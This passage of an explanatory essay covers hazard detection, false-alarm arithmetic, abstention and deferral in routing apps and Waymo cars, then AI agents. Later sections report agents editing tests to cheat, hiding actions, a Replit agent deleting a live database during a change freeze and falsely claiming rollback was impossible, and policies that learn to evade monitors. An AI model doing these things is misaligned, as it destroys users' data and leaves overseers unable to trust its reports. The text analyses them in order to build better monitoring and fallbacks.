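A good published score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere. In image tests reported in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a simple confidence method has an average false-positive rate of about 58%. A variant of the Mahalanobis method averages 44%, but its rate ranges from 18% on one set of unfamiliar images to 83% on another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 methods on 56 models and found that a method reliable on one kind of unfamiliar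 image may fail on others. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changes with the kind of data the system learned from, and that most of these differences were too large to be statistical ties.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors help with chatbot failures that nobody trained for. Developers often run a *guard model*, a second model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models were trained on most known failures, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on data that left out seven kinds, including extreme sycophancy and lying about failed tool calls. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations would trigger an alarm.

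Alone, the guard model caught an average of 39% of the unseen failures. In the training data, every tool call had succeeded and was labeled "safe", so the guard model tended to pass conversations in which a call failed and the chatbot lied about it. Feng and colleagues then added a Mahalanobis detector and one based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The combination still caught only 45%, though this was a bigger gain than they got from a guard model 20 times larger. The 1% figure also covers only familiar conversations. Harmless conversations in a language missing from the training data might trigger the alarm much more often, and Feng and colleagues included safe conversations in Swahili to test for this.

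### Why no detector works for every shift

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend proofs they first published in 2022 about when detection is possible at all. They call detection *learnable* if some algorithm, trained only on *n* familiar examples, satisfies

expected error − lowest achievable error ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) shrinking to 0 as n grows

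for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that the designer wants to allow for.

If the designer allows for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data, detection isn't learnable. One obstacle is that the two kinds of data may overlap. In the invented detour example, 90% of evacuated streets look empty, but so do 2% of safe ones. A detector that uses only whether a street looks empty can't separate the two groups, however many streets it is trained on. Another measurement, such as how many phones left the street in the previous half hour, might separate them.

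Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result and explain why detection is difficult. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples alone don't determine whether an input in a gap is a familiar kind that the sample missed or something new.

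The failure disappears if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from all the familiar ones. A detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer with more training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the number of examples needed has a fixed limit if the familiar data occupy a region of limited size, but not in general.

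They suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data often have helpful structure of this kind. Fang and colleagues similarly find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training images in both subject and style, but they still conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". An evacuated street is a hard case because it can look exactly like a quiet one.

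### How often an alarm is right

Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare. In the invented example, 100 out of a million detours are under evacuation, averaged over the year. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of safe detours. It then flags 95 detours under evacuation and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so only about 1% of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

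The same detector works much better when it runs only on detours that look empty. About 20,000 safe detours and 90 evacuated ones look empty, so 0.45% of them are under evacuation. The detector flags about 200 of the safe ones and 85 or 86 of the evacuated ones, so about 30% of its alarms are right. It raises fewer than 300 alarms instead of 10,000. The company loses little by ignoring the other streets, because the app recommends only detours that look empty.

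Both results follow from one rule:

odds of a hazard after an alarm = odds before × (share of hazards caught / false-alarm rate)

Here the last factor is 95. For half the alarms to be correct on all detours, the company would have to cut false alarms to about 1 in 10,500. With the 45% recall that Feng and colleagues achieved, the factor is 45. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contained an unforeseen failure, fewer than 1 alarm in 200 would then be correct.

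| Where the detector runs (invented) | Evacuated, before any alarm | Evacuated, if the alarm sounds | Evacuated, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| All detours, whole year | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.0005% |
| Empty-looking detours, whole year | 0.45% | 30% | 0.02% |
| Empty-looking detours, fire day | 70% | 99.6% | 11% |

On the fire day, almost every alarm is right. The danger is in the detours that raise no alarm, because 11% of them are also under evacuation (last column). That share rises to nearly a third if detouring traffic has filled most of the safe streets, so that 90% of the empty-looking ones are evacuated.

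The calculation assumes that the detector catches 95% of evacuated streets and flags 1% of safe ones, whether or not the streets look empty. A detector that scores emptiness breaks this assumption. If all of its false alarms fall on empty-looking streets, it flags half of the safe streets in that group, and fewer than 1% of its alarms there are correct. So the second check should use different information from the first. A fire department's evacuation boundaries are a good choice, because the department doesn't draw them based on how empty a street looks.

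### Detecting misbehaving policies

A company can also run a detector on a trained policy before deploying it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) proposed this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* after the experiments mentioned earlier, in which five of nine proxies led to reward hacking. In four of the nine, the behavior changed abruptly as they trained larger models, so someone who tested only the small models would have had little warning. For example, only the larger models learned to stop cars on the highway on-ramp.

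Their detector compares a new policy with a *trusted policy*, one that people have checked and found acceptable but not excellent. The detector runs the new policy in a simulator and, at regular steps, measures how much its choice of actions differs from the trusted policy's in the same state. It uses two measures of difference, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. Each policy's anomaly score is either the mean difference over the run or the range (the largest difference minus the smallest).

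They tested this on five sets of policies. One of the researchers had labeled each policy as acceptable or problematic using the true objective, which the detectors couldn't see. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors.

| Simulation and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
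| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which detector suits a new task. The mean may miss a policy that behaves normally except at a few crucial moments, which could explain why the range did better in the pandemic simulation. The samples are also small. The 88.1% score comes from 6 problematic policies and 7 acceptable ones, so the detector ranked 37 of 42 pairs correctly.

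Pan and colleagues suggested adding a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behavior, but warned that the policy would then optimize against the detector. The policy might learn to avoid detection rather than the behavior itself.

Later researchers applied the idea to AI systems that write code, where cheating might mean altering the tests that the code has to pass. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, say they modeled their approach on that of Pan and colleagues. They had an AI agent generate long coding sessions, kept 517 that human engineers had checked, and asked language models to identify the 268 that involved cheating. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. F1 scores reflect both missed cheating and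 false alarms, so they are not the share of cheating caught.

Comparing sessions probably helps because, like a trusted policy, it shows the detector what normal work looks like. All the models did better when more of the other sessions were honest. They often missed cheating if the user in the session had accepted the result, which would be a serious weakness in a monitor for sycophancy. The tested models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

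A transcript may not contain the evidence needed to detect an exploit. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model's judgment on 40 agent runs, giving it the task description, the transcript and the outcome. The model flagged 35% of the runs that exploited the scoring and 62.5% of the legitimate ones, so a run it flagged was less likely to be an exploit than one it passed. The people who decided the correct labels had also used the grader's source code and records of how the environment was set up.

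Other researchers monitor a model's internal activity instead of its output. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, compares monitoring single features of the output, such as length or formatting, to "whack-a-mole". *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activations while the model is writing. The monitor's signals corresponded to outputs that a separate evaluator judged harmful.

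Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a monitor can't detect reward hacking from the training record alone. They consider a model that earns a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. The accepted answers might all be correct, or some might be wrong. If the checker accepts the same answers in both cases, training produces exactly the same record, so any monitor raises the alarm equally often in both, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

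The proof doesn't cover a monitor that has some other knowledge of which answers are correct, as a language model reading code might. Moya and colleagues recommend audits to check whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In their experiments, a correction based on audits of some answers reduced accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers. For a routing app, the equivalent would be to send someone to look at the street or to ask the fire department.

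### What map companies do about fires, floods and closures

Map companies get most of their information about hazards from authorities and drivers. One official list, Traffic Scotland's *Current Incidents*, gives the road, direction, type and start time of each incident. According to an entry from November 3, 2025, officials were diverting traffic on the A83 at the Rest and Be Thankful onto the Old Military Road because of bad weather. An app that read the whole entry could follow the officials' diversion instead of calculating its own. The entry has no end time, so the app would also have to keep checking whether the entry was still listed.

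Waze depends on an authority to supply the boundaries of its fire evacuation zones, as its 2017 closures depended on reports from officials and volunteers. A flood might reach an app as an official closure or as a driver's hazard report. According to *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026), Google Maps shows drivers' reports of crashes, construction and objects on the road to other drivers in the area and asks them to confirm each one. If nobody does, the report normally expires.

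Even when a navigation app correctly registers a road closure, it can send drivers somewhere worse if it has too little information about the alternatives. Supercar Blondie's *Canadian authorities warn drivers to be careful using Google Maps* reports that after a major road closure in Coldstream, British Columbia, the app apparently directed drivers across private lawns, muddy fields and closed roads covered in snow.

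### False closures and stale reports

A false alarm on a map can put people in danger, though the false-alarm calculation treats it as a nuisance. In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a main road through the Scottish Highlands, as closed when it was open. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that the app sent drivers onto a single-lane road through villages in Perthshire. Some drivers had to reverse when they met oncoming traffic, and others sped past people's homes. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the traffic paralyzed three villages for a whole weekend and that some residents couldn't leave home. Google said it had fixed the problem, but users were still reporting trouble days later.

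The cause is unclear. The app may have applied a nearby closure to the wrong stretch of road. Transport Scotland's *A9 Dualling* announced that Rotmell Road, which joins the A9 in the same area, would close from June 22 for up to a year. But that closure was already three months old at the time of the error, and neither account of the fault mentions it.

Comparing the three kinds of evidence might have exposed the mistake. The map showed the A9 as closed, but phones should still have been moving along it at normal speeds, and the app was suddenly recommending a country lane to main-road traffic. A company has reason to build such a check because, according to deCourville, a similar error affected several German highways during a busy holiday period in June 2025.

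Letting moving phones cancel a closure automatically would be risky, though. On the morning of the Skirball Fire, residents and fire trucks were moving inside the evacuation zone, and an app following that rule might have reopened those streets to commuters. Phones can also make a clear street look jammed, as an artist in Germany showed in 2020 by using 99 of them to create a false traffic jam on Google Maps.

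In October 2026, Google Maps had trouble removing old reports. According to users McNeal cites, drivers' reports stayed on the map for hours or even days, apparently mostly in the American Midwest. The article describes confusion about the map but no diverted traffic. Still, reports soon become useless as warnings if they don't expire. If a crash takes an hour to clear but its report stays up for 24 hours, only about 1 in 24 reports on the map is true at any moment.

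Shorter expiry times are also risky, because other drivers must confirm a report before it expires. Someone on a busy highway will pass the hazard within minutes, but nobody is left on an evacuated street to confirm the report, so it may expire while the fire is still burning.

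## Deciding when to withhold a recommendation

Detecting a hazard prevents harm only if the system then does something safer. On April 20, 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo told the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". According to Electrek (2026), the water swept it into Salado Creek, where it stayed for days.

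The detector worked here, but the response to it failed. The car needed to *abstain*, that is, to withhold a recommendation or action and fall back on something safer. The recall report doesn't explain why the software kept the car going. Stopping on a road with a 40 mph limit is also dangerous because of the traffic behind, so slowing down may have been a compromise that made sense for smaller hazards.

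### Floods after the recall

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It had already applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This is abstention for a whole area and period. It doesn't rely on the car to judge the water, but somebody has to know in advance that a flood is likely.

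That would have been possible in San Antonio, where two flash flood warnings were in effect, according to Fox Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. It wasn't possible a month later in Atlanta, where an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road on May 20 before the National Weather Service had issued any alert, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* adds that none of the company's own triggers had taken effect either.

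Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta newspaper AJC, was riding in another Waymo that afternoon and got stuck three times (AJC, 2026). Once, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Later, under a bridge, it took the right lane, which had more water, while cars in the left lane were getting through. We can't tell from her account why the car chose that lane. But if the lane was emptier because drivers were avoiding the water, the flood may have made it look better, just as an evacuation makes a street look better by emptying it.

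Waymo then suspended service in more cities. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* lists Atlanta, Nashville and four cities in Texas. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week, according to AJC (2026).

On November 18, Waymo had tracked a storm approaching San Francisco and reduced its fleet, but it did not pause service until about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. By then, at least one car was blocking a flooded street. Waymo acted earlier before the next storms, stopping all service in the city from 4 a.m. on November 23 with no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

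In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked on May 11 for a description of the permanent remedy. Waymo doesn't appear to have announced one by early December. The November pauses suggest that it still relied mainly on keeping its cars off the road in heavy rain.

### Closed freeway lanes and a good average

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a similar problem at Waymo, whose cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps in April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on May 18.

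The report gives two possible causes, and both may apply. The software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or it may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second is another failure of response, but that priority may also have actively steered the car toward the closed lane. The report doesn't name the hazards, but if they included other vehicles, the closure made the lane look safer, because a lane behind cones has no traffic.

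Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software from June 16, and began returning to freeways on June 25. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. We can't tell whether the update reduced the rate of incidents without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

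On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The state cited the cars' repeated entries into construction zones where people were working, and one car's attempt to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. It considered the earlier restrictions and corrective actions before deciding, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else. As of November 30, it was recalling 4,488 vehicles over entries into closed lanes but had no final remedy.

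Meanwhile, Waymo's average record was very good. In September the company reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

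These averages are compatible with a serious problem in closed lanes. Waymo's figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. If all 24 closed-lane entries had also injured somebody in the same period, the total would have been 209, and the reduction would still have been about 80%. A regulator who looked only at the average would have seen almost no change, although road workers would have been in much greater danger.

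### The rule for abstaining

A system should abstain when the expected harm of acting exceeds the expected benefit. C. K. Chow worked out the rule for pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *t* for no answer, the system should answer only when its best guess has a probability of at least 1 − *t* of being right. For example, if abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error, that probability must be at least 90%.

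For a detour, the rule is to abstain when

probability of the hazard × harm > benefit

Suppose the detour saves 10 minutes and, as in the earlier invented example, has a 0.45% chance of being under evacuation. The app should withhold it if encountering the hazard is worse than a delay of 10 / 0.0045, or about 2,200 minutes (37 hours). The table shows how quickly this break-even point changes with the probability.

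| Detour that saves 10 minutes (invented) | Chance of evacuation | Withhold it if the harm is worse than |
|---|---|---|
| Any detour, whole year | 0.01% | 69 days |
| Looks empty, whole year | 0.45% | 37 hours |
| Looks empty and a detector has raised an alarm | 30% | 33 minutes |
| Looks empty, fire day | 70% | 14 minutes |

People will disagree about how bad the harm is, because that is a judgment. But whether designers think an evacuated street is as bad as a one-hour delay or a 10-hour delay, they will withhold the detour on the fire day and recommend it on the year-round figure. They need to agree instead on which row applies.

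Using the wrong row does much more harm in one direction than the other. If the app uses a 0.45% chance of the 10-hour harm, it calculates that the detour will save each driver 7.3 minutes on average. If the true chance is 70%, the detour instead delays each driver by an average of 410 minutes. The opposite mistake withholds a good detour, and each driver loses only 7.3 minutes on average. If the app can't tell which kind of day it is, it should withhold the detour once the chance of a fire day exceeds about 1.75%.

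The benefit in the rule is relative to the fallback, which may also be dangerous. If the driver's usual route has a 1% chance of the same 10-hour harm, abstaining loses an average of six minutes to that risk, in addition to the 10 minutes the detour would have saved. The app should then accept a detour with a hazard probability of up to 2.7%, instead of 1.7%.

The San Antonio car had very little to gain by continuing, since nobody was in it. Suppose losing the car costs $100,000 and stopping to ask for help costs $50. Stopping is then better if the chance of losing the car is above 0.05%. If "potentially" in the recall report means anything like a 10% chance, continuing was the worse choice. Stopping would cost more than $50 if it risked a rear-end collision, but the car might have been able to turn around instead.

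### Coverage and error

Chow's rule requires a probability, but many systems have only a confidence score, which ranks cases from more to less certain. In *selective prediction*, the system answers when this score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and *selective error* is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold normally lowers both coverage and selective error.

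Selective error, the error rate among the recommendations a system makes, has to be reported together with coverage, the share of cases in which it makes one. A company judged on selective error alone could improve it by withholding recommendations in every difficult case, and could avoid errors entirely by never making a recommendation.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to set a threshold for withholding answers so that the error rate on the remaining answers stays below a chosen limit with high probability. They tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, and counted an answer as wrong if the correct label wasn't among the classifier's five best guesses. They could guarantee with 99.9% confidence an error rate of at most 2% while the classifier answered almost 60% of the time. The guarantee requires new photos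 to come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold.

The detour example shows what happens when they don't. The earlier detector caught 95% of evacuated streets and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones. Over the year, an app that withholds every flagged detour recommends 98.6% of the detours that look empty, and 0.02% of the ones it recommends are under evacuation. On the fire day, the same app with the same threshold recommends 33% of the detours that look empty, and 11% of the ones it recommends are under evacuation, an error rate almost 500 times higher.

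An 11% chance of a 10-hour harm means losing 64 minutes on average, so even the detours that pass the detector aren't worth taking. But the drop in coverage is a useful warning. If an app normally passes nearly 99% of detours and suddenly passes a third, something has gone wrong across the area, and the company could suspend all detours there without knowing the cause.

### Why confidence fails in unseen states

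A confidence score is *calibrated* if the system is right about 90% of the time when the score is 90%, and likewise for other scores. Developers check this by counting how often the system was right in situations they have data on. They have no data on unseen states, so the score for those states is an extrapolation.

Some extrapolations go badly wrong. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) studied a very common type of neural network in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*. The network's calculations are made of straight-line pieces. Far enough from the training data, an input is on the last piece, and the gap between the scores of the top two labels keeps growing as the input gets stranger. With two labels,

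confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

so a gap of 1 gives 73% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. They prove that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Such a network may therefore be most confident about the inputs it knows least about.

Better calibration wouldn't keep an app from recommending an evacuated street, because the app's confidence concerns only the travel time.

Instead of relying on the score, a designer can check how much experience supports it. If a detour saves 10 minutes but risks a 10-hour harm, it breaks even when the probability of harm is 1.7%. It takes about 180 independent trips without harm to be 95% confident that the true probability is lower. So the app could withhold any detour with fewer than 180 harmless trips in similar conditions. Most streets would reach that number for ordinary Wednesdays within weeks, but none would reach it for days when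 a fire shuts the freeway.

This rule would withhold many harmless detours, such as one along a newly opened road, and it would treat trips with unrecorded harm as harmless. Somebody also has to decide which conditions count as similar.

### Deferring to a person

Instead of abstaining, a system can pass the case to somebody. Sending the cases with the lowest confidence is the obvious method, but the person may find those cases just as hard. A better rule is to defer when

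model's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

In *learning to defer*, the system uses past cases to learn when it tends to be right and when the expert does. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) do this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* by training a classifier with "ask the expert" as one additional label.

An invented example shows how a model and a dispatcher together can make fewer errors than either alone. Suppose 90% of cases are ordinary, and the model errs on 1% of these and the dispatcher on 3%. On the unusual 10%, the model errs 40% of the time and the dispatcher 10%. Alone, the model has an error rate of 4.9% and the dispatcher 3.7%. If the model defers exactly the unusual cases to the dispatcher, the rate falls to 1.9%. If half the unusual cases look ordinary and the model keeps them, the rate is 3.4%, only slightly better than the dispatcher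 alone.

Some of the best results come from medicine. In *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a deferral system on past cases. Compared with the usual double reading in British breast cancer screening, it cut false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers.

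Those results may not carry over to floods and fires, because a hospital's difficult scans arrive at a fairly steady rate, while a storm can make every car need help at once. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, quotes a San Francisco rider, Edward Frazer, whose Waymo pulled over more than 10 times in an hour and a half on November 18. Frazer could no longer reach support and guessed that too many people were calling.

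If each of 500 cars asked for help as often as Frazer's pulled over, and each request took a staff member three minutes, the fleet would make about 3,300 requests an hour and keep 167 people busy. If each car needs help once every 10 hours on a normal day, three people can handle the same fleet. A company that staffs for average demand will run out of people in the conditions it hired them for. In Atlanta, Knudsen's car twice needed a remote agent to reverse it out of water, and the initial estimate for roadside help was 54 minutes.

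### Comparing the fallbacks

The next table compares several fallbacks for the invented detour, using the 10-minute saving and the 10-hour harm. Each figure is the average minutes a driver gains or loses compared with staying on the usual route, which is assumed to be slow but safe. Half of drivers follow the warning and stay on that route, and a full stop delays a driver by 30 minutes. The person consulted is always right but takes five minutes to answer on an ordinary day and an hour on the fire day.

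| Response (invented) | Ordinary day, 0.45% risk | Fire day, 70% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the detour | gains 7.3 | loses 410 |
| Recommend it with a warning | gains 3.6 | loses 205 |
| Keep the usual route | 0 | 0 |
| Full stop | loses 30 | loses 30 |
| Ask a person | gains 5 | loses 57 |

**A warning** is easy to give and leaves the choice to someone who may be able to see the smoke, but it only works if people heed it. The hikers on the Howe Sound Crest Trail had a warning on their printout. In the table, the warning would have to persuade about 98% of drivers on the fire day to bring the average loss below 10 minutes, which is a lot to expect. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were probably unimportant, and frequent false alarms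 teach people to dismiss real ones.

**The previous route** does best on the fire day only under the table's assumption that it is safe. It is dangerous for a driver whose usual route runs through the evacuation zone. It may also be closed, as the 405 was in 2017. An app that falls back on the previous route needs to check that it is safe and open.

**A full stop** is often the safest choice for a driverless car's passengers, but it may harm other people. On November 18, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting onto San Francisco's Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. It had done what the San Antonio car should have done, but it still made things worse for everyone behind it. On a canyon road that 600 cars an hour were using to escape a fire, a car that stopped for 20 minutes would hold up 200 of them. The 30 minutes in the table doesn't include delays to other cars.

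Where a car stops also matters. Knudsen's car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a church parking lot that was flooded. And if a fleet shares the same software, it may stop all at once. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) mentions a malfunction in April that left more than 100 Baidu robotaxis frozen in traffic in Wuhan. A car should therefore identify somewhere to stop before it needs to, and staff need a way to move it.

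**Asking a person** is better than the other fallbacks on an ordinary day, when there is time to ask, but may be worse than recommending the usual route in a disaster. The system needs a second fallback for when nobody answers. A routing app could recommend the usual route after two minutes without a reply.

**A halted release** protects everyone, even from hazards nobody has identified, and doesn't require anyone to make a decision in seconds. OpenAI could have held back its April 2025 update when testers said it felt off. But a halt also gives up the benefits. At the rates in the independent study, every million miles that moved from Waymo to human drivers would add about 2.8 crashes. That figure may not apply to freeways, since Waymo opened them to riders only in 2025 and the study presumably contains few freeway miles. California also halted only the freeway trips, so most of the service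 continued.

Someone also has to decide when the halt ends. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the state wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that it has given no timeline. Miles without a crash would be poor proof, because most miles contain no closed lane. It would be more useful to count the closures the cars have passed. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. It can collect these without putting driverless cars back on the freeway, since it is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel. Each takeover by a specialist would have to count as a failure.

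## Applying these measures to AI agents

A driverless car acts without waiting for anyone to accept a recommendation, but it still chooses among roads and lanes that already exist. An *AI agent*, a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, can choose from a much wider range of actions. A coding agent, for example, can write commands that nobody has written before, read any file it can open and use any password it finds there.

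Since nobody can list an agent's options in advance, a designer can't check them all or assume they come from a known baseline. The agent may also take hundreds of actions on one task, so small risks add up. Some of those actions are irreversible, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

An agent can also affect the evidence people use to check it, for instance by editing a test or misreporting what it did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent concealed something or tried to avoid detection.

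### How small risks add up over a task

Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a task takes 200 independent actions. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A company running 1,000 such tasks a day would have about 20 disasters a day. To reduce the risk to 1 in 1,000 tasks, it would have to cut the risk per action to 1 in 200,000. It would then need about 3,000 independent tasks without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that it had succeeded. A backup might be cheaper. If it let the company recover from nine in ten disasters, the chance of a permanent loss would be 0.2% per task.

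Real actions aren't independent. Suppose the average risk per action is still 1 in 10,000, but all of it falls on the 1% of tasks in which the agent holds a password to a live system. Each action in those tasks has a 1% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster across all tasks falls to 0.9%, but it is 87% for a task in which the agent holds such a password. As with the fire day, the company needs a separate figure for the dangerous cases.

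Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how far a model's errors repeat. They wrote 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants and asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their probability of getting 16 answers in a row right, four for each variant in a group, averaged only 85.8%.

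The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 70%. The actual score was higher because the model kept failing the same few questions. Across all the models, questions that a model got wrong on all six tries accounted for roughly half of the shortfall. Repeating a step and taking a majority vote would therefore correct only some of the errors.

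A second model may not catch those errors either. In one group of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while nearly all handled the other three.

These figures don't translate directly into failure rates for agents, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed and tested the models without tools. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for an agent that operates a screen than for one that types commands. The study does show that a small difference on a single try can become a large one when a model must be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the first measure and by 29.4 on the second.

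### A database that was always safe to delete

An agent's objective can also favor disasters, which the 2% calculation treats as accidents. Suppose a company trains an agent to fix failing services and scores it on how quickly it gets each service working again. The agent can find and repair the fault in 40 minutes, or delete the database and rebuild it from a setup script in 5. The databases in its practice environments hold only sample data, which the script restores. Training therefore favors deletion, and the agent later deletes a database full of customers' orders.

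Live data are an unseen state here because no practice environment contained any. The loss is also an unrecorded harm, since the company's score would show a very fast repair even on the live system.

For navigation accidents, the test for steering was to imagine the hazard gone and score the route again. With an agent, the action itself usually causes the harm, so the test is to score the action as if it had left the data intact. A rebuild that first copied the data and then restored it might take an hour, longer than the ordinary repair. The rebuild is fast because it destroys the data, so this is active steering.

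The risk of deletion rises with the number of plans the agent drafts. If 2% of drafts involve deleting the database, those drafts are always the fastest, and the agent always runs the fastest plan, it deletes the database 2% of the time with one draft, 18% with 10 and 64% with 50. Training the agent on the score can be even worse, because it makes deletion more common among the drafts.

The company could put data in some of the practice environments and count losing them as a 10-hour delay. Suppose the agent can also spend a minute checking whether a database holds anything important. If a share *s* of the practice databases do, the average costs in minutes are

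always delete: 5 + 600s
check first, then delete or repair: 6 + 35s

Checking is the better choice once *s* exceeds about 1 in 565, so a share of one practice database in 500 would be enough. A larger share would probably teach the agent faster, because it would meet the penalty more often. The sample data also have to look like real data, because learning to search for a file called "important" wouldn't help the agent recognize customers' orders.

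*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a real case that came close to this. Developers on one team had turned off approvals for individual commands because the interruptions slowed their work, and their agents could reach the production databases that customers rely on. Two agents deleted tables there. Both were temporary tables that a developer had just made and planned to rebuild, so the team lost nothing. But no safeguard would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one before the command ran. An agent that learned from this team's records would also see only that deleting production tables is harmless.

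### Agents that deleted live data

The best-known accounts of agents destroying data come from the data's owners. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was posting about an app he was building with Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reports from his posts that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the data.

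The deletion looks more like error than steering. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, so it is hard to see what task it could have advanced, although we can't tell from his posts what Replit's training rewarded. The false statement about the rollback is worrying in a different way, because someone who believed it might have given up on recovering the data.

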